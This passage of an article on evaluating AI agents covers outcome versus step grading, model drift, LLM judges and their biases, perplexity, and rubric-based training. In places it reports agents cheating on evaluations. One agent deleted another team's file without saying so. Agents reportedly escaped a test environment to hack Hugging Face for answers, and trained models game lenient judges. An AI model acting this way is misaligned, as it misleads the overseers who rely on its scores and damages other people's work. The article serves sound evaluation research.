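Tests that prescribe an agent's steps are harder to defend. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Ozdemir's own agent looked up the structure of the database in only about 80% of conversations. In one of the others, it wrote a working query without the lookup, and a test that required that step would have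 marked it as a failure.

Some steps are part of the job, however. Anthropic's sample test for a customer service agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity as well as process a refund. A company would want to know if the agent skipped that check, even when the right customer got the money.

Cheating is a stronger reason to examine the steps an agent takes. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and uses it to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A test that measured only free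 space would have counted this as a success.

Agents can also get the answers by cheating. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the incident and gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model can therefore seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

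A better check of the result would catch some of this. Anthropic recommends checking the state of the world after the agent finishes, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, instead of trusting the agent's claim that it booked one. In the storage case, the test could check that the other team's files were still there. But the designers would have to anticipate each kind of damage. Anthropic therefore also has people read transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, before it trusts a score. A sensible compromise for most teams is to grade results automatically, require specific steps only when the steps themselves matter, and read a sample of transcripts.

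Ozdemir would start by testing an agent's first step, because he says that is usually where agents fail the most. He gives no figures for this claim, but his database experiment fits it. The agent sometimes answered without using any tool, and most of those answers were wrong. However, he didn't count how many failures began at each step.

The claim could also be true but not very useful. Imagine an agent that needs ten steps, has a 95% chance of getting each one right, and can't recover from a mistake. It fails most often at the first step because it doesn't always reach the later ones. But the first step accounts for only 5 of the 40 failures in every 100 runs, so a team that tested only the first tool choice would miss seven out of eight failures. A team can find out where its own agent fails by noting the first wrong step in each failed transcript.

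### Why run the tests again?

A model that passes before launch may fail after the provider updates it. Ozdemir cites a fall in GPT-4's maths score from 84% to 51%, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, and the June version wrote about four, often just "[No]". Over the same period, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

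The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried 500 composites and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

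Chen and colleagues later added the 500 composites and got the figures Ozdemir quotes, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. The new composites included easy cases such as even numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any with a factor below 30. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 scored in March. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that it could test for primes, though this doesn't prove it used such a shortcut, and Chen and colleagues judged its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they read.

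Ozdemir's advice to keep testing still holds despite this criticism, because a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version added formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% for the earlier version. A product that ran the code directly would have broken even though the model had become better at programming.

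OpenAI let customers keep using a dated version for only a few months, so they could delay the change but not avoid it. Anthropic recommends collecting the tasks that an agent already handles reliably and rerunning them after every change. The expected score is near 100%, which makes small drops easier to notice. On 100 questions, the standard error is about one point for a model that scores 99% and four points for one that scores 80%.

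Ozdemir also expects customers to ask about new products and to phrase old questions in new ways, so rerunning the original test isn't enough. The team has to keep adding questions from recent use, then run the old model on the expanded test before comparing it with a new model.

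## Can one language model grade another?

A team can rerun its test after every change only if marking the answers takes little work. A program can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing letters, but it can't easily mark a reply to an angry customer, because there are thousands of good replies. Older metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can give a good answer a low score and a wrong answer a high one. If the reference answer is "We will refund you by Friday", then "The money will be back in your account this week" shares almost no words with it, while "We will not refund you by Friday" shares nearly all of them.

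People can mark such answers, but this is slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, an LLM that grades or compares a model's outputs. The team can give the judge one answer and a rubric, which might tell it to give a point for the right refund date and fail any reply that promises something the company doesn't offer. Or the team can show the judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better.

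A rubric is more useful than a comparison for deciding whether a product is ready to launch, since the better of two answers may still be bad. Comparisons are better at picking up small differences, but their number grows quickly, since 20 prompts make 190 pairs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons do when a team changes the judge.

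### Ozdemir's $200 experiment

In December 2023 Ozdemir tested GPT-4 as a judge and published the results in his newsletter as *AIs Supervising AIs*. He gave it 4,877 pairs of AI answers, about 3% of his dataset, and stopped there because the bill was approaching $200. GPT-4 rated each pair on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the first answer) to 9 (strong preference for the second), with 5 meaning that either would do. He asked for the reason before the score and set the temperature to 0.3 for consistency.

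The dataset already included a score for each answer, which Ozdemir describes as human. He subtracted the first answer's score from the second's and converted the difference to his 1-to-9 scale. GPT-4's rating matched the converted score in only 6% of cases and came within one point in 25%. GPT-4's ratings also lacked the peak at 5 that the converted scores had. Even when both answers had the same score, GPT-4 tended to prefer one, more often the first. Its most common rating for those pairs was 2, which it gave nearly twice as often as the next most common, 7. Ozdemir's answer to whether LLMs can label data like people was "not really", at least for an off-the-shelf model with a basic prompt.

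The 6% figure is hard to interpret. A random pick from the nine numbers would match about 11% of the time and would usually have a 33% chance of being within one point. GPT-4 did worse on both measures, so these results may reflect how it used the scale more than which answers it preferred. Suppose the first answer scores 9 out of 10 and the second scores 7. If Ozdemir's conversion is linear, the pair gets 4.2, a slight preference for the first answer. A judge that rates the pair 2 prefers the same answer but is marked wrong, even with a point of leeway.

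A more informative measure would be how often the judge and the people pick the same winner. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Guessing between two answers would give about 50% agreement.

Ozdemir's "human" scores may not have come from people. His file, `comparison_data_v2.json`, has a similar name to `comparision_data.json`, which Peng, Li and colleagues released with *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023). Their file contains answers from three models, scored by GPT-4. They used 52,000 instructions, and three answers to each would make 156,000 pairs. Ozdemir's 4,877 pairs would be 3.1% of those, which fits his "about 3%". The similar name and size don't prove that the scores are the same. If they are, he was comparing GPT-4 with itself under two sets of instructions, and the 6% isn't based on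 human scores.

His finding that GPT-4 favoured the first answer depends less on who gave the scores. But he doesn't describe swapping the order, so the first answers may have been better in ways the scores didn't reflect. Zheng and colleagues did swap the order, using pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%, so Ozdemir was probably right about the bias.

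He ended by advising anyone who still wants an LLM to label data to include examples of good judgments in the prompt, explain in more detail what makes an answer better, and have a person check at least a few of the results. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much. They warn that consistent judgments aren't necessarily accurate.

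### How closely does the judge match people?

Ozdemir later advised choosing the judge whose grades match people's, not the one that gives the highest scores. A judge that passes every answer makes a product look excellent. If most of the answers are good, its grades can also seem to match people's well.

Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they agree on 84. If each had picked their 90 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

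κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Given the totals, the judge and the person must have passed the same 82 answers and failed the same 2. The figure is low because the judge caught only 2 of the 10 answers that the person failed, and those are the answers the team most needs to find. A person who checks a handful of random results, as Ozdemir suggests, may not see any of them. A larger sample that deliberately includes plenty of bad answers would be a better check.

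Real judges can be just as lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by Ahmed, Sahai and Leong at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 LLMs. The models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, then each judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

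A team that knows how lenient its judge is can correct the overall score. Imagine that 80% of a product's answers are right, and that the judge passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. It will pass 0.96 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 91.8% of them. The team can work backwards from that figure:

(0.918 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.80

Ahmed and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea, a regression that estimates each judge's two rates from human labels. With human labels for five models' feedback, its largest error was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of the 14 judges. A simpler rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, reduced the error to 2.8%.

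The correction has limits. The labels took about 200 person-hours, far more than the week Ozdemir allows for building a test set. The correction fixes only the average, so the team still doesn't know which answers are wrong. With a judge as lenient as the one in the example, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected score.

### Have newer judges improved?

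The best ones have. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They measured positional bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer, with every pair shown in both orders. These are six of the judges:

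| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Positional bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that is good at predicting which answers people prefer may be poor at spotting errors. A team should test a judge on the team's own task, as it should with the models being graded. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these models might do better with it on.

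On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, yet no kappa was above 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for the gap, can't fully explain it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.78 for 85% raw agreement. Their kappa also appears to include the pairs that people called ties, which their raw figure leaves out. Much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner where people saw none, as GPT-4 did in Ozdemir's experiment.

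### Will the judge give the same verdict twice?

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges and ruled out chance as the cause of the bias toward one position. The size of the bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on length.

The direction of positional bias also varies. Ozdemir's GPT-4 preferred the first answer, but Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that eight models together chose the second about 61% of the time. Padolsey's tests for the Collective Intelligence Project covered about a dozen models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Telling the judge to avoid positional bias didn't reliably help, and with one style of label it increased the preference for the second answer by over five points. Zheng and colleagues propose a safer remedy, asking the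 judge twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Repeating the question without swapping the order of the answers can be misleading. For *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the rate would probably be lower for a typical product. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

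Yagubyan also shuffled the order between repeats, so the 13.6% mixes random variation with positional bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates the two for four small models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Repeating the question in the same order changed none of each judge's 100 verdicts, but swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, so repetition alone would not have revealed the bias.

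When a judge scores one answer at a time, the order of answers can't affect the score, but the layout of the rubric can. Padolsey found that one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, and 4 when it scored other criteria as well. On another item, the average score for sexism was 1.68 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale of A to E. To compare this month's scores with last month's, a team therefore has to keep the judge, the rubric and the scale the same, or regrade the old answers.

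The judge may also need to be given the right answer. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade maths answers, it accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve itself. Asking it to reason first reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3.

### Can a team use the model's confidence instead?

Ozdemir's Pearson course also covers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It doesn't need a judge's verdict, only the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

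perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every word a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

Ozdemir explains the idea with Mars and Earth. Suppose a model reads "Humans live on" and gives "Earth" a probability of 80% and "Mars" 1% (the numbers are invented). The perplexity of the next word is 1.25 if it is "Earth" and 100 if it is "Mars". Here the true word has the lower perplexity, but a model trained mostly on novels about Martian colonies might reverse the two probabilities, and then the false word would have the lower perplexity.

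Perplexity measures how closely a text resembles what the model learned to expect, so a common misconception can score better than a surprising fact. Teams can use it to find garbled text or to check whether fine-tuning has made a model better at predicting their company's documents, but it can't replace fact-checking.

### What if the rubric becomes the reward?

Ozdemir points out that a team can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them by the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is attractive for work such as customer replies, where a program can't check the result. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with feedback, has a section on such rubrics and another on over-optimisation, where a model earns higher rewards without getting better at the job.

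This is another case of Goodhart's law, and a lenient judge makes the problem worse. The judge that passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones still scores right answers higher on average, so training should help at first. But if the model produces a kind of wrong answer that this judge always passes, that kind will score higher than right answers, and further training will favour it.

Zheng and colleagues found one such trick without any training. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, making the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers among their 21 judges, which suggests that this trick would now work less well. However, they tested the judges on existing answers.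 Training can generate thousands of variations and reinforce whatever scores well, including tricks nobody has thought to test for.

A team that trains on a rubric should therefore keep some questions out of training and have people grade the model's answers to them. If the judge's scores keep rising while the people's scores don't, the model is learning to raise the judge's scores without giving better answers, and the team should stop training and fix the rubric.
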